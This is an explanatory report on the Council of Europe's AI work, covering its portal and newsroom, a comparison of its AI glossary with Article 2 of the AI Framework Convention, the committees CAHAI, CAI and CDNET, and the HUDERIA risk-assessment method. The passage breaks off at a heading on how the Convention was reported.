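# The Council of Europe's AI portal, glossary and news coverage of the AI Convention

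## What does the Council of Europe publish about AI, and where?

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ten states founded it in 1949. It deals with every field of government except national defence, and it works mainly through treaties. It has produced about 200, on subjects including data protection, cybercrime and domestic violence, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *AI and Human Rights*, the programme note for a conference talk. In 2019 it began the work that led to a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). More than one of its offices now writes about AI, and their publications appear on several websites.

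People often confuse the Council of Europe with the European Union, partly because two EU bodies, the European Council and the Council of the European Union, have almost the same name. The EU's 27 member states all belong to the Council of Europe as well. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in those states, such as its AI Act. The Council of Europe cannot pass such laws, but it can draw up treaties, which bind only those that choose to join, and make non-binding recommendations to governments. Its European Court of Human Rights does issue binding judgments, but the court is also based on a treaty. The EU can itself join Council of Europe treaties, and the Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified the AI treaty on 15 May 2026.

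The Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their representatives in Strasbourg, makes the decisions. It adopts treaties and recommendations and sets up committees. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, can press governments but cannot bind them. According to a Council of Europe overview of its digital work, PACE called on the Committee of Ministers to draw up a binding instrument on AI and later published an opinion on the draft. Steering committees of government representatives, each covering one policy field, prepare the texts and advise the Committee of Ministers. The one for AI is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET).

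The steering committee for education, for example, approved a draft recommendation on AI literacy at its meeting of 18–20 March 2026 and planned to send it to the Committee of Ministers for adoption in June, according to the Council of Europe's *The Steering Committee for Education (CDEDU) approves a landmark framework* (2026). The Committee of Ministers adopted it in the first week of September.

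A treaty takes effect in stages, and knowing the terms for them makes news about it easier to follow. By signing a treaty, a state formally declares its support and should then do nothing to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty's obligations do not yet apply to it and may not for years. Ratification is the later act, usually after a vote in the national parliament, by which the state consents to be bound. Entry into force is the date from which the treaty binds the states that have ratified it, and the treaty itself sets how many ratifications this requires.

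The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention") is a treaty that requires its parties to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also sign it.

### The channels

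The Council of Europe's specialist channel for AI is its site at coe.int/ai, which holds the glossary and the committee pages. The front page introduces the Convention and offers an overview of the Council's AI activities in five languages, including Japanese. The site also has a news page, separate from the main newsroom, which listed 19 notices from mid-May to 24 November 2026. Many of them cover the work of CDNET and the staff around it, such as a speech by the Chair, a training course and a session at a United Nations forum. The news page is the best place to track the Convention and HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The notices are lightly edited, and the surname of CDNET's Chair appears as Hernández Ramos in one and Fernandez Ramos in another.

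Newcomers will probably land first on *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the theme page of the Council of Europe's main portal. It sets out four priorities (human rights, transparency and accountability, ethical integration, global collaboration), but they are too general to help readers predict what the organisation will do next. Its short guide to who does what is more useful. CDNET coordinates the work between governments and acts as "custodian" of the Convention, the European Court of Human Rights decides cases that involve AI, and the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers, advises on safeguards where AI affects how a country is governed. The guide is selective; the older overview of digital work has fourteen entries for specialised bodies with some stake in AI, including those for cybercrime, children's rights, culture and the efficiency of courts.

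The newsroom, also on the main portal, carries press releases from the Media Department, which sets the editorial strategy for the whole portal. The department works under the Private Office of the Secretary General, the organisation's chief official. An earlier version of the Council of Europe's *Media contacts* lists press officers under a Directorate of Communications, so older references to that name concern the same work. The Council of Europe's *Promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law* includes "targeted media outreach and narrative-building" among the department's aims. The press releases are useful for dates, names and links to the adopted texts, but they are unlikely to dwell on a text's weaknesses.

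The newsroom does not handle news for the whole organisation either. The current version of the Council of Europe's *Media contacts* lists separate press contacts for the Assembly, the Court and the Commissioner for Human Rights. The Assembly and some of the specialist teams also run their own news sites. For example, the Council of Europe's *AI and human trafficking* (2026), posted on the human trafficking site on 16 September 2026, announced a policy brief on the ethical use of AI in that field. The theme page's news list for the same month has no entry for the brief.

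Committee pages hold agendas and meeting reports. The reports are drier and more exact than the news notices, and readers need them to learn how a decision came about. The Council of Europe's report on CDNET's first meeting, held on 15–17 April 2026, covers each agenda item and records what the committee decided. The AI site's notice on the second meeting, held in October, gives the main result (two new parts of HUDERIA) and an attendance of 170.

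Finally, the Treaty Office keeps an online record for every Council of Europe treaty, including the Convention, which is number 225 in the series. The record lists each signature and ratification with its date, along with any reservations or declarations, and is more authoritative than any news item on whom the treaty binds. Figures published elsewhere can go out of date. For example, a Council of Europe leaflet from 2026 lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, but its signatory count will be out of date after the next signature.

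### The newsroom in autumn 2026

In September and October 2026 the newsroom also published items that do not directly concern the Convention, and these give a fair idea of its range. On 4 September the Council of Europe announced the recommendation on AI literacy, which the Committee of Ministers had adopted that week in Monaco. In it, the Committee asks the 46 governments to help people of all ages understand AI, use it responsibly and recognise where it threatens their rights. The recommendation's 22 guiding principles are based on a model with human, technological and practical dimensions, in which the human dimension takes priority. AI literacy in this sense means understanding how AI affects society as well as how the tools work.

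The release says the recommendation gives concrete effect to Article 20 of the Convention, which commits the states that have joined to promote digital literacy. This is accurate about the subject matter but easy to misread. The recommendation is not binding, and by the organisation's own 2026 count only the EU had ratified the Convention, so Article 20 did not yet bind any of the 46 governments. The release also simplifies the text's structure by grouping the seven recommendations under six headings, such as curricula and professional development. In the official summary, the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026), those headings organise the measures for implementing the recommendations. The release omits some of the duties in the seven recommendations, including a review of implementation within five years.

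News outlets republish press releases of this kind with little change. Eunews' *Council of Europe places education at the heart of response* (2026), published the same day, follows the release almost paragraph by paragraph, but it places the ministers' meeting in Munich instead of Monaco.

Equality bodies, the public institutions that help people who have suffered discrimination, often cannot tell whether an algorithm played a part in a case. The Council of Europe's item of 17 September, *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026), introduces a step-by-step method for them by Louise Hooper, Ylja Remmits and Ioanna Papageorgiou. An equality body first identifies the algorithmic systems involved, then gathers the information it needs, assesses the case legally and technically, and looks for possible remedies. The method came out of a two-year project with equality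 bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal. The line under the headline credits the Council of Europe with funding the tool, and the text further down adds that the EU co-funded the project. The EU is a separate organisation, but the two share money and staff time on AI.

On 2 October the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and work, under the headline that the AI transition "must be human-centred and protect workers". One of its committees had taken the same position on 9 September, and the theme page lists both stages. Such resolutions state the Assembly's position, and governments don't have to act on them.

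A few days later, the Council of Europe signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft in Strasbourg. On 7 October, the trade outlet AI News reported the signing in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* (Daws, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) calls the agreement a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its announcement includes a photograph of its Secretary General, Alain Berset, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, looking at the European Convention on Human Rights. There are no particular duties for either side in that stated purpose, and the headline adds only that the setting is "the age of AI".

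The Council of Europe's earlier deals with Microsoft were more specific. The Council of Europe (2013) announced that Microsoft would contribute to Cybercrime@Octopus, a project to help countries apply the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, with activities from 2014 to 2016. Microsoft had been a partner on cybercrime since 2006. The Council of Europe's *Assessing challenges* records a looser arrangement from November 2017, when the Secretary General signed partnership agreements with eight technology firms and six associations in the form of an exchange of letters. The 2026 agreement's stated aim is closer to those letters than to the 2013 project, though later projects could make it more concrete.

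### Which subjects recur

The October 2026 version of the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* includes a list of dated news items. Of the six newest, two are about work, and there is one each about education, discrimination and copyright. The sixth announces that Prince Albert of Monaco and the President of Portugal will address the Assembly, which suggests that the list is not filtered very strictly.

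Education and equality are the most consistent themes over the year. In March the Council of Europe (2026) announced a recommendation on equality and AI and another on technology-facilitated violence against women and girls. On 4 December the Council of Europe's press centre led its news with a resolution by education ministers on educators in the age of AI. On the AI site's news page, by contrast, four of the 19 notices feature HUDERIA, three deal with data protection, and several others concern AI in public administration, including town halls and procurement.

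Risks from advanced AI hardly appear. These are dangers that grow with a system's capability, such as people losing control of it or using it to build weapons, and none of these headlines is about them. The closest is a notice of 24 November about a statement to a UN Security Council debate on new technologies and international peace and security. Berset has argued in *TIME* magazine, in a passage reprinted in the 2026 leaflet, that the law must also cover future AI, but his point is about how to draft the law. The AI literacy summary, by contrast, describes AI without qualification as "unable to truly think, understand or reason like humans" and as a tool without real agency, though this is disputed.

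Headlines are a coarse measure, since a text can discuss a subject that its title doesn't mention. Still, the pattern fits the organisation's mandate. A human rights body tends to deal with AI where it affects people such as pupils, job applicants or claimants. Defence is outside the Council's remit, although the Assembly's legal affairs committee produced a report on lethal autonomous weapons in January 2023.

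### Upkeep

The news pages are current to within days, but the reference pages vary a good deal in how up to date they are. The steering committee CDNET began work on 1 January 2026, according to *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*, a notice from CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. The theme page already names CDNET in its guide to who does what. The overview of digital work doesn't name it, and still describes its predecessor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), as working on HUDERIA, although the CAI's mandate ended in 2025.

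The worst example of outdated content is an inventory headed "Work in progress", which the Council of Europe (2024) last updated in November 2024. It sorts legal instruments, studies and Assembly reports by subject, and it is still the fullest list of its kind and the quickest way to find a document from before that date. However, its status labels are no longer reliable. Guidelines on AI in journalism with a deadline of 2024 are still tagged "ongoing", as is the draft recommendation on equality and AI, which the Committee of Ministers has since adopted as CM/Rec(2026)1. The project with the Belgian, Finnish and Portuguese equality bodies, whose promised outputs include an assessment protocol, is also listed as ongoing, although it held its closing event on 17 September 2026.

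## How does the AI glossary define its terms, and does it match the Convention?

The AI site's glossary and the Convention define different things, so a reader who relies on the glossary will misjudge what the treaty covers. In November 2025, the Council of Europe's online *Glossary* had 16 short entries, from "algorithm" to "pseudonymisation". Ten concerned data, including big data, metadata, open data and personal data. The page suits someone who needs to follow a discussion about AI but doesn't need to build or regulate it.

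Four entries hold most of the technical content. An algorithm is a finite series of formal rules that produces a result from some input. Artificial intelligence is a set of sciences, theories and techniques for reproducing human cognitive abilities by machine. The entry adds that some experts criticise the term and separate "strong" AI, which could handle very different problems independently, from "weak" AI, which performs extremely well in its own field. Machine learning builds a mathematical model from data, and a training phase sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into results. A neural network is an assembly of simple units that each turn inputs into outputs by precise rules. Its design began as a rough imitation of biological neurons and later moved closer to statistics. "Deep learning" has only a pointer to the entries on machine learning and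 neural networks, and neither explains it. (It means machine learning with neural networks of many layers.)

### Where the text came from

Nearly all of this text has a counterpart in a document about courts. In December 2018, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, adopted an ethical charter on AI with a 22-term glossary. CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2019) covers all 16 of the site's entries, many of them almost phrase for phrase. The six terms missing from the site are anonymisation, data, expert system, legal tech, open source software and predictive justice.

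Small differences in the English suggest two separate translations from French. CEPEJ writes of a "finite sequence" of rules where the site has a "finite suite", and *suite* is the French word for a sequence. The site's glossary is undated, so the order of the two texts is uncertain. But the site's entry on open data still includes examples, such as case-law databases and the anticipation of court decisions, that fit a charter for judges better than a general AI site.

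CEPEJ wrote its definitions to explain the terms in one document, its charter, and preferred narrow ones. Its AI entry ended with a note that the tools in the charter all used machine learning and so counted as "weak" AI. The site's version leaves out that note, so it looks like a general definition of AI.

### A field and an object

Article 2 of the Convention defines an "artificial intelligence system" as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input ...". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, may influence physical or virtual environments. The article adds that systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

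The glossary defines AI as a field of science and engineering, while Article 2 defines a system, which, unlike a field, a government can test before use or withdraw from service. The explanatory report to the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms that the treaty does not aim to regulate AI technologies as such. Article 2 also makes no comparison with human minds, so nobody applying it has to decide whether a fraud detector "reproduces" a human ability. This helps because AI has no single accepted definition, as the preparatory committee CAHAI remarked.

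The Convention's drafters took the wording from the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised on 8 November 2023. The OECD's text differs from the Convention's in little more than using "can" instead of "may". According to the explanatory report, the drafters valued the quality of the OECD's work and wanted countries to use the same terms. The EU's AI Act uses a close variant of the definition. States that join the Convention may specify the definition further in their own law but may not narrow it.

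### What each part of Article 2 means

The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains the definition piece by piece for government officials. It relies heavily on an explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2024) published in March of that year.

**Objectives** are explicit when a developer encodes them, for example as an error to minimise or a reward to maximise. They are implicit when nobody has stated them and an observer has to deduce them from the system's behaviour. Implicit objectives can arise from the training data, so a system without a stated goal can still meet the definition.

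**Inference** is the key term in the definition. Engineers normally use the word to mean a finished system turning an input into an output. In Article 2 it also covers the build phase, in which a model is derived from data or other inputs. Deriving a model this way is the main difference from traditional software, where people write all the rules.

**Outputs** differ in how much they leave to people. They range from predictions, which someone still has to act on, to decisions, which leave the least to people because the system changes its environment directly or directs another entity to do so.

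**Autonomy** is the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement. **Adaptiveness** is the ability to change behaviour in response to new data, as when speech recognition adjusts to one person's voice. Article 2 sets no minimum level of adaptiveness, so a model that stays fixed after training can still be an AI system.

### Three cases

Suppose a welfare office calculates benefits with a program whose hand-written rules set a fixed sum for each child and reduce it as income rises. The program fits the glossary's entry on algorithms exactly. It may also fit the entry on AI, which mentions complex tasks that people used to do, since caseworkers once did these calculations. But it is almost certainly not an AI system under Article 2 of the Convention, because it infers nothing, and the explanatory report contrasts AI systems with simpler software whose rules come solely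 from people.

It is harder to tell whether an expert system counts as AI. CEPEJ's charter describes it as software with a store of facts, a store of rules and an "inference engine" that combines them to reach new facts. People usually write those rules too, which suggests it doesn't count. However, the OECD counts knowledge-based approaches as AI, and the handbook lists human-written rules among the possible inputs.

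The EU has had to draw the same line because its AI Act applies only to systems that meet the Act's definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are meant to help providers and others apply that definition. The guidelines do not govern the Convention, but the handbook cites them. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the definition covers systems that infer from encoded knowledge but not those that only execute predefined operations. By that reading, a benefits program that reasons through hundreds of interlocking rules on residence, disability and household status could count as AI even though nobody trained it on data. The site's glossary doesn't help classify such a program because it has no entry for "expert system".

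A bank might train a credit-scoring model on past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. The glossary covers this model under machine learning. The model also meets the Convention's definition of an AI system in Article 2 because it has an objective (accurate prediction), uses inputs such as income and payment history, scores applicants by a method learned from data, and produces an output that affects who gets a loan. The explanatory report lists decisions on creditworthiness among the uses whose effects states should consider.

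Simple models are more contentious. Many credit scores come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weights a set of factors and converts the total into a probability. According to Reed Smith, the Commission's guidelines exclude some systems based on traditional methods such as linear or logistic regression, on the grounds that they don't go beyond basic data processing. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that logistic regression falls within the AI Act when it supports decisions about people, such as whether they qualify for public assistance. ICCL's view is more convincing for the Convention, because the weights in a fitted regression come from data and Article 2 has no exception for simple models. If people had chosen the weights by hand, the score would be in the same position as the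 benefits calculator.

The glossary's entry on chatbots calls them conversational agents that hold a dialogue with a user, and gives "empathic robots" for patients and customer service as examples. This describes both older chatbots that offer fixed answers from a menu and modern ones built on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce language. The definition in Article 2 of the Convention covers the language model, which takes a prompt as input and generates content using patterns it learned in training, but probably not the menu, which is a set of hand-written rules. If the language model can also book an appointment or cancel a payment, its outputs include decisions, which the definition also covers.

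### Errors and gaps

The glossary has no entry for generative AI, language models or AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision). By November 2025, ChatGPT had been available for three years, so a newcomer would probably have looked for at least the first two.

The glossary also contains a technical mistake in its entry on machine learning, which lists three categories and calls the third "unsupervised learning by reinforcement". In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with the right answers attached. In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in data without such answers. Reinforcement learning is a separate method, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. CEPEJ's charter lists the three categories correctly, so the error probably came from translation or editing.

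The privacy entries use the wording of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is EU law, although many Council of Europe members are outside the EU. The Council has its own data protection treaty, Convention 108, and CEPEJ's charter takes its definition of data processing from the revised version. The two definitions of processing overlap heavily, but only Convention 108's expressly includes "logical and/or arithmetical operations" on personal data, which is a fair description of what an AI model does with it.

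Two of the GDPR entries also leave out essential words. The profiling entry omits the requirement that the processing be automated, which is central to the GDPR's definition. The pseudonymisation entry lacks the words that make it a definition, so it reads like a rule that nobody may link data to a person without additional information.

Other sites copy such wording. REFRAIME's *Glossary*, for example, credits its definition of personal data processing to the Council of Europe, although the definition rewords part of the GDPR. It also uses the Council of Europe's entry for "artificial intelligence", but takes its definition of "AI system" from the EU's AI Act.

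In 2026 the glossary's address led instead to the Council of Europe's general AI page, which had an introduction to the Convention and an invitation to a policy summit on 29–30 September 2026, but no definitions. The Council of Europe may have withdrawn the glossary deliberately, or the change may be a side effect of reorganising the site. Anyone who quotes the glossary should give the date of the copy they used.

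### The newer glossaries

The 2026 handbook comes from the Steering Committee for Human Rights, and its chapter on technical concepts is also online as the Council of Europe's *AI Systems*. The chapter covers 13 terms, of which ten concern AI systems and the parts of Article 2, and the other three are transparency, explainability and interpretability. Footnotes trace most definitions to the Convention's explanatory report, the OECD memorandum or the Commission's guidelines, and the chapter also lists a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) among its sources. Its definitions are therefore far easier to check than those in the old glossary, which gives a source only for some of its privacy terms.

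The handbook is not a full replacement, though, because it has no entries for machine learning, personal data, generative AI or agents. According to one footnote, the handbook's definitions correspond to CEPEJ's online Cyberjustice Glossary, but only one of the 13 terms, AI system, has an entry there.

CEPEJ's online glossary has more than 70 entries, most with an example from the justice system. CEPEJ has replaced its 2018 definition of AI, the closest match to the AI site's, with the Convention's, but the AI site was still showing the older definition. CEPEJ's glossary lists reinforcement learning correctly and takes its definition of data processing from Convention 108. It covers generative AI, large language models and foundation models, but not agents. Some examples are out of date. It lists Google's Bard and Gemini as separate tools, although Bard was renamed Gemini.

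CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) describe "hallucinations" as outputs without support in the source text or in reference knowledge. Some contradict the source, and others add false or impossible information to it.

### Which definition to cite

Article 2 is the text to cite for any question about what the treaty covers. The explanatory report helps explain it but is expressly not an authoritative interpretation. The OECD memorandum is the better source for the individual parts of the definition, and the handbook gives officials a shorter version. For EU matters, the AI Act's own definition applies, together with the Commission's guidelines.

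CEPEJ's online glossary is the best of the Council of Europe's lists for everyday terms such as machine learning or language model, especially in work on courts. Definitions of personal data and its processing should come directly from Convention 108 or the GDPR, depending on which law is at issue. The AI site's old glossary is mainly worth citing as a record of how the organisation explained AI to the public before it had a treaty definition.

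## What did the committees CAHAI, CAI and CDNET do?

Three committees have led the Council of Europe's work on AI since 2019. CAHAI studied whether a treaty was feasible, CAI negotiated one, and CDNET now promotes it. HUDERIA, the risk assessment method, began under CAHAI and is still being expanded.

### CAHAI and its two documents

The Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in September 2019. According to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)*, CAHAI's mandate was to examine, after broad consultations, whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI could recommend a treaty but had no mandate to negotiate one.

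In its feasibility study of December 2020, CAHAI found that human rights law already applied to AI but that no international treaty dealt with AI specifically. Many existing rights are worded so broadly that their meaning for AI is unclear. The right to a fair trial, for example, doesn't settle how much a defendant may learn about software that rated them likely to reoffend. Some safeguards that CAHAI considered essential, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency, also lacked a firm legal basis.

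The study set out several options. Governments could update existing treaties, for instance by adding a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights or extending Convention 108, though Convention 108 covers only personal data. They could negotiate a new treaty, either a detailed convention or a framework convention that sets broad principles and leaves more to national law. They could also rely on non-binding guidance, which governments can agree on faster but can also ignore more easily. CAHAI favoured a combination of binding and non-binding texts.

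Its second document, the December 2021 paper on possible elements of a legal framework, recommended a binding treaty covering AI across all sectors and said further instruments could supplement it in particular sectors. The paper raised the possibility of bans or moratoriums on uses with unacceptable risks, such as some forms of social scoring. It called for impact assessments but proposed putting the detailed model for them in a separate, non-binding document.

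That document became HUDERIA. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), one of CAHAI's working groups had commissioned the original proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI and data science.

### The CAI and the closed drafting group

The CAI took over in 2022. Each of the 46 member states sent representatives, and the EU, the United Nations, the OECD, technology companies, academics and civil society groups also took part. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists 14 observer states, including Argentina and Uruguay. Accounts of the negotiations usually give 11, because Cameroon, Ghana and Ecuador joined later. The Committee of Ministers admitted Ecuador in September 2025, a year after the Convention opened for signature.

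The CAI held 14 plenary meetings between April 2022 and November 2025. The first ten led up to the Convention, and six of those took place in 2023. The CAI finalised the text at the tenth, on 11–14 March 2024. The last four dealt mainly with HUDERIA.

The main dispute over procedure began at the third plenary, in January 2023, when the CAI moved the drafting from the plenary to a separate group open only to potential parties to the treaty. The news site Euractiv reported that month that the United States had requested the change because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to non-government participants. Civil society observers objected to losing access to the negotiations over the wording. The United States was also an observer in the CAI, but it kept its seat in the drafting group because it could join the treaty.

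When the Convention opened for signature in September 2024, the newsroom quoted the then Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, who credited the text to an "open and inclusive approach". "Inclusive" is a fair description of the plenaries, where civil society groups kept their seats, but it is misleading about the drafting. The CAI did publish several drafts on which anyone could comment, but a draft shows only what governments have agreed so far. Observers outside the drafting meetings could not see who had asked for a clause to be weakened or answer the argument for it.

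The committee page doesn't clear this up. It has agendas and reports for the plenaries and for 11 meetings of the Bureau, the small group that steers the committee, but no separate records of the drafting group. The page also has a message from Mario Hernández Ramos, who became Chair in September 2024. He praises both states and civil society for their part in drafting the Convention and writes that the committee is beginning to feel like "a small big family", but he doesn't mention the dispute.

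### HUDERIA, step by step

HUDERIA has two layers. The Methodology describes the process in general terms, and the Model provides detailed questions and examples for each part. Public bodies and companies can both use HUDERIA, and they may reorder its four elements or apply only some of them.

A national benefits agency might want an AI system that learns from past decisions to sort applications into "probably eligible" and "probably not eligible". The Council of Europe gives a classifier for social benefits as one of its examples of a system with national reach.

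**Context-based risk analysis (COBRA)** comes first and has four steps. The first step is scoping, in which the agency writes down what the system is for, what data it will use, how much staff will intervene and who could be affected. The Council of Europe's shorter web summary, *HUDERIA*, leaves out scoping and so lists only three steps.

It then looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm but not necessarily its cause. These can come from the setting, such as a history of discrimination in benefit decisions; the design, such as a model whose rejections nobody can explain; or the deployment, such as caseworkers who have no training in when to overrule the model.

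Next the agency maps possible impacts and makes a first estimate of four variables for each one:

- **Scale** is the seriousness of the harm.
- **Scope** covers how many people it affects and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how far those people can be restored to their earlier situation.
- **Probability** is how likely the harm is.

The first three variables together make up severity. A payment that arrives a week late may be easy to put right, while a wrongful refusal that leads to eviction is grave and hard to undo, even if it happens to few people. HUDERIA has no formula for combining the variables. Users may choose a numerical score, a risk matrix or a judgement in words, and they are advised to consider both rare, grave harms and common, minor ones.

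The last COBRA step is triage. The agency can stop the assessment if the risks are insignificant, abandon the system if it is incompatible with human rights, or continue to the other elements. To help with the decision, HUDERIA has "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, such as whether existing methods would do the job better. If most delays come from missing documents, for example, a reminder letter might help more than a classifier.

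**Stakeholder engagement** adds the views of people the system could affect. The agency identifies these groups and considers how its own team's background limits what it can see (HUDERIA calls this "positionality reflection"). For example, a team of salaried software engineers may not realise how irregular a cleaner's monthly income can be. The agency then sets objectives, chooses a method and consults the groups. An online survey would miss claimants without internet access, so interviews at benefit offices could work better. This element is optional, and its depth depends on the risks found earlier.

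**Risk and impact assessment** repeats the analysis in more detail for systems that may pose significant risks. The agency first works out how each harm could come about, then reassesses the four variables. HUDERIA particularly emphasises exposure here, meaning the share of a group that suffers the harm. If the system wrongly rejected 2% of all applicants but 12% of those with irregular incomes, an agency that looked only at the overall figure would miss the problem. The agency should also ask about cumulative effects. For example, a wrongful refusal does more damage if a housing office's system treats it as a sign of fraud.

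**The mitigation plan** ranks responses in order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. The agency could avoid many wrongful refusals by using the system only to speed up approvals and leaving every doubtful case to staff. If it lets the system recommend refusals, it could reduce the harm by having a caseworker check each one. Restoring would mean reinstating a benefit and paying the arrears, and compensation is for losses the agency can't reverse. The plan also assigns responsibilities and, where appropriate, explains how claimants can seek a remedy, which requires giving them enough information to challenge a decision.

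The agency then reviews the assessment periodically until it retires the system. A change in benefit law could suddenly make the training data misleading, and a recession could bring in applicants unlike those in past records.

The process is thorough but flexible enough that two agencies could both follow HUDERIA, assess the same classifier with different methods and reach different risk levels. The agency that wants the system may also be the one assessing it. HUDERIA suggests publishing the findings and bringing in outside experts, but it requires neither.

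### Adopted, approved, not binding

| Part of HUDERIA | Status |
|---|---|
| Methodology | CAI adopted it on 28 November 2024; Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025 |
| Model: COBRA resources | CAI adopted them on 5 November 2025; Committee of Ministers approved them on 25 February 2026 |
| Model: stakeholder engagement | CDNET adopted it at its meeting of 21–23 October 2026 |
| Model: roles and responsibilities | CDNET adopted it at the same meeting |
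| Model: procurement, interoperability, templates | Due by 31 December 2027 |

Ministerial approval does not make the HUDERIA methodology or its COBRA resources binding. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) on the CAI's last plenary, the committee adopted the COBRA resources as a non-binding tool and sent them to the ministers only "to be taken note of". An earlier Council of Europe draft of the methodology, which the civil liberties group Statewatch has online, described the core of HUDERIA as "an obligation to address a certain number of questions", but the final text contains no such obligation.

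Sources differ on how HUDERIA relates to the Convention. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) describe the first part of the Model as a way "to support the implementation" of the treaty. The preface to the COBRA resources states that HUDERIA is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention", nor an aid to interpreting it. The preface is the safer guide to HUDERIA's legal status. A state that joins the Convention must meet the treaty's requirements on risk management. It can do so with HUDERIA, another method or one of its own, but using HUDERIA does not in itself prove compliance.

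So far there is more evidence of training than of results. About 90 people from justice ministries, parliaments, data protection authorities and other bodies attended a course in Strasbourg in June 2025. Ukraine has tried the method in its sandbox for AI and blockchain start-ups, a programme in which companies develop products with advice from officials. In November 2026 local and regional authorities from 18 European countries attended a course in Paris, according to the Council of Europe. None of this shows whether an assessment has changed or stopped a system. By the end of June 2027, CDNET is due to set up an online platform with the OECD to collect examples of HUDERIA in use, which may provide better evidence.

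### CDNET's mandate and first year

On 18 November 2025, two weeks after the CAI's last plenary, the Committee of Ministers' deputies decided to establish CDNET. Its terms of reference run from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2027 and provide for two three-day plenaries a year. Each member state has one vote, while civil society groups and most observer states have none.

As "custodian" of the Convention, CDNET tracks and promotes signatures and ratifications until the treaty enters into force and its parties set up their own body, the Conference of the Parties. CDNET's mandate gives it no power to investigate how a country uses AI.

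Most of the work is on documents. The terms of reference list 11 tasks, all with the same top priority, so the deadlines are a better guide to what comes first. The first two parts of the HUDERIA Model were due by the end of 2026. A study of AI trends that raise human rights issues is due by mid-2027, and a report on the Council of Europe's strategic vision for emerging technologies is due by the end of 2027.

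In April 2026, the committee's members had not yet decided whether it would deal only with AI, although its name is broader. The Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026), the official report of the first meeting, leaves that decision to the committee. Members showed interest in quantum technologies, neurotechnology, AI companions and robotics, among other subjects.

Some members wanted the HUDERIA draft on stakeholder engagement to include more on what is distinctive about AI, and there were calls to give more attention to people whom a system affects indirectly. The committee also set up online working groups on procurement and interoperability. It put off the templates until the other parts were further along.

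CDNET adopted the parts on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities at its second meeting, in October, about ten weeks before the deadline. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists the third plenary for 6–8 April 2027.

### What the notices leave out

The Council of Europe's news item on the April meeting, *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg*, leaves out much of what is in the official report. It names the Chair and Vice-Chair and lists the topics in general terms. It gives the dates as 16–17 April, while the official report gives 15–17 April because it includes a conference on the first day.

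The notice mentions civil society observers but doesn't give their number or explain how they were admitted. The report lists 34 organisations, including digital rights groups, the European Trade Union Confederation, the International Chamber of Commerce and standards bodies such as ISO. The committee handled former CAI observers by written procedure, while new applicants had to appear at a hearing. Homo Digitalis, a digital rights group on the list, had also been an observer in CAHAI and the CAI.

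The notice also does not mention a dispute over one applicant, the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH). Türkiye objected to admitting it, and on 16 April the committee unanimously decided in line with the objection. The Netherlands had the question reopened the next day. Members could not agree unanimously on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, so they postponed that decision to a written procedure on 8 June. The report, also dated 8 June, lists INACH's admission as pending.

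The official report is on the Council of Europe's document server in French. An English version on an outside site, the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), has the same 34 names and the same account of the INACH dispute. It is still marked as a draft, so the French text is the one to quote.

Other records give details that rarely make the news. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) identifies delegates by name and post. Albania's delegates included a cyber analyst from the state police, who joined online. The report of the CAI's last plenary records that the organisation's internal oversight office had begun evaluating the relevance, effectiveness and added value of its AI work.

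These reports usually attribute opinions to "some members" or "several members", so a researcher can find out what the committee decided and when, but often not which countries argued for it. The INACH entry is unusual in naming the governments on each side.

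## How was the Convention reported, and what is its legal status?

The Convention gained ten signatories in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, but in December 2026 it still did not bind any of them. It needs five ratifications to enter into force and had two at the end of October. The Council of Europe's notices are accurate on who signed and when, but less helpful on how far the treaty is from entering into force, and at least one outside site has mistakenly announced that it has done so.

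### The press release from Vilnius

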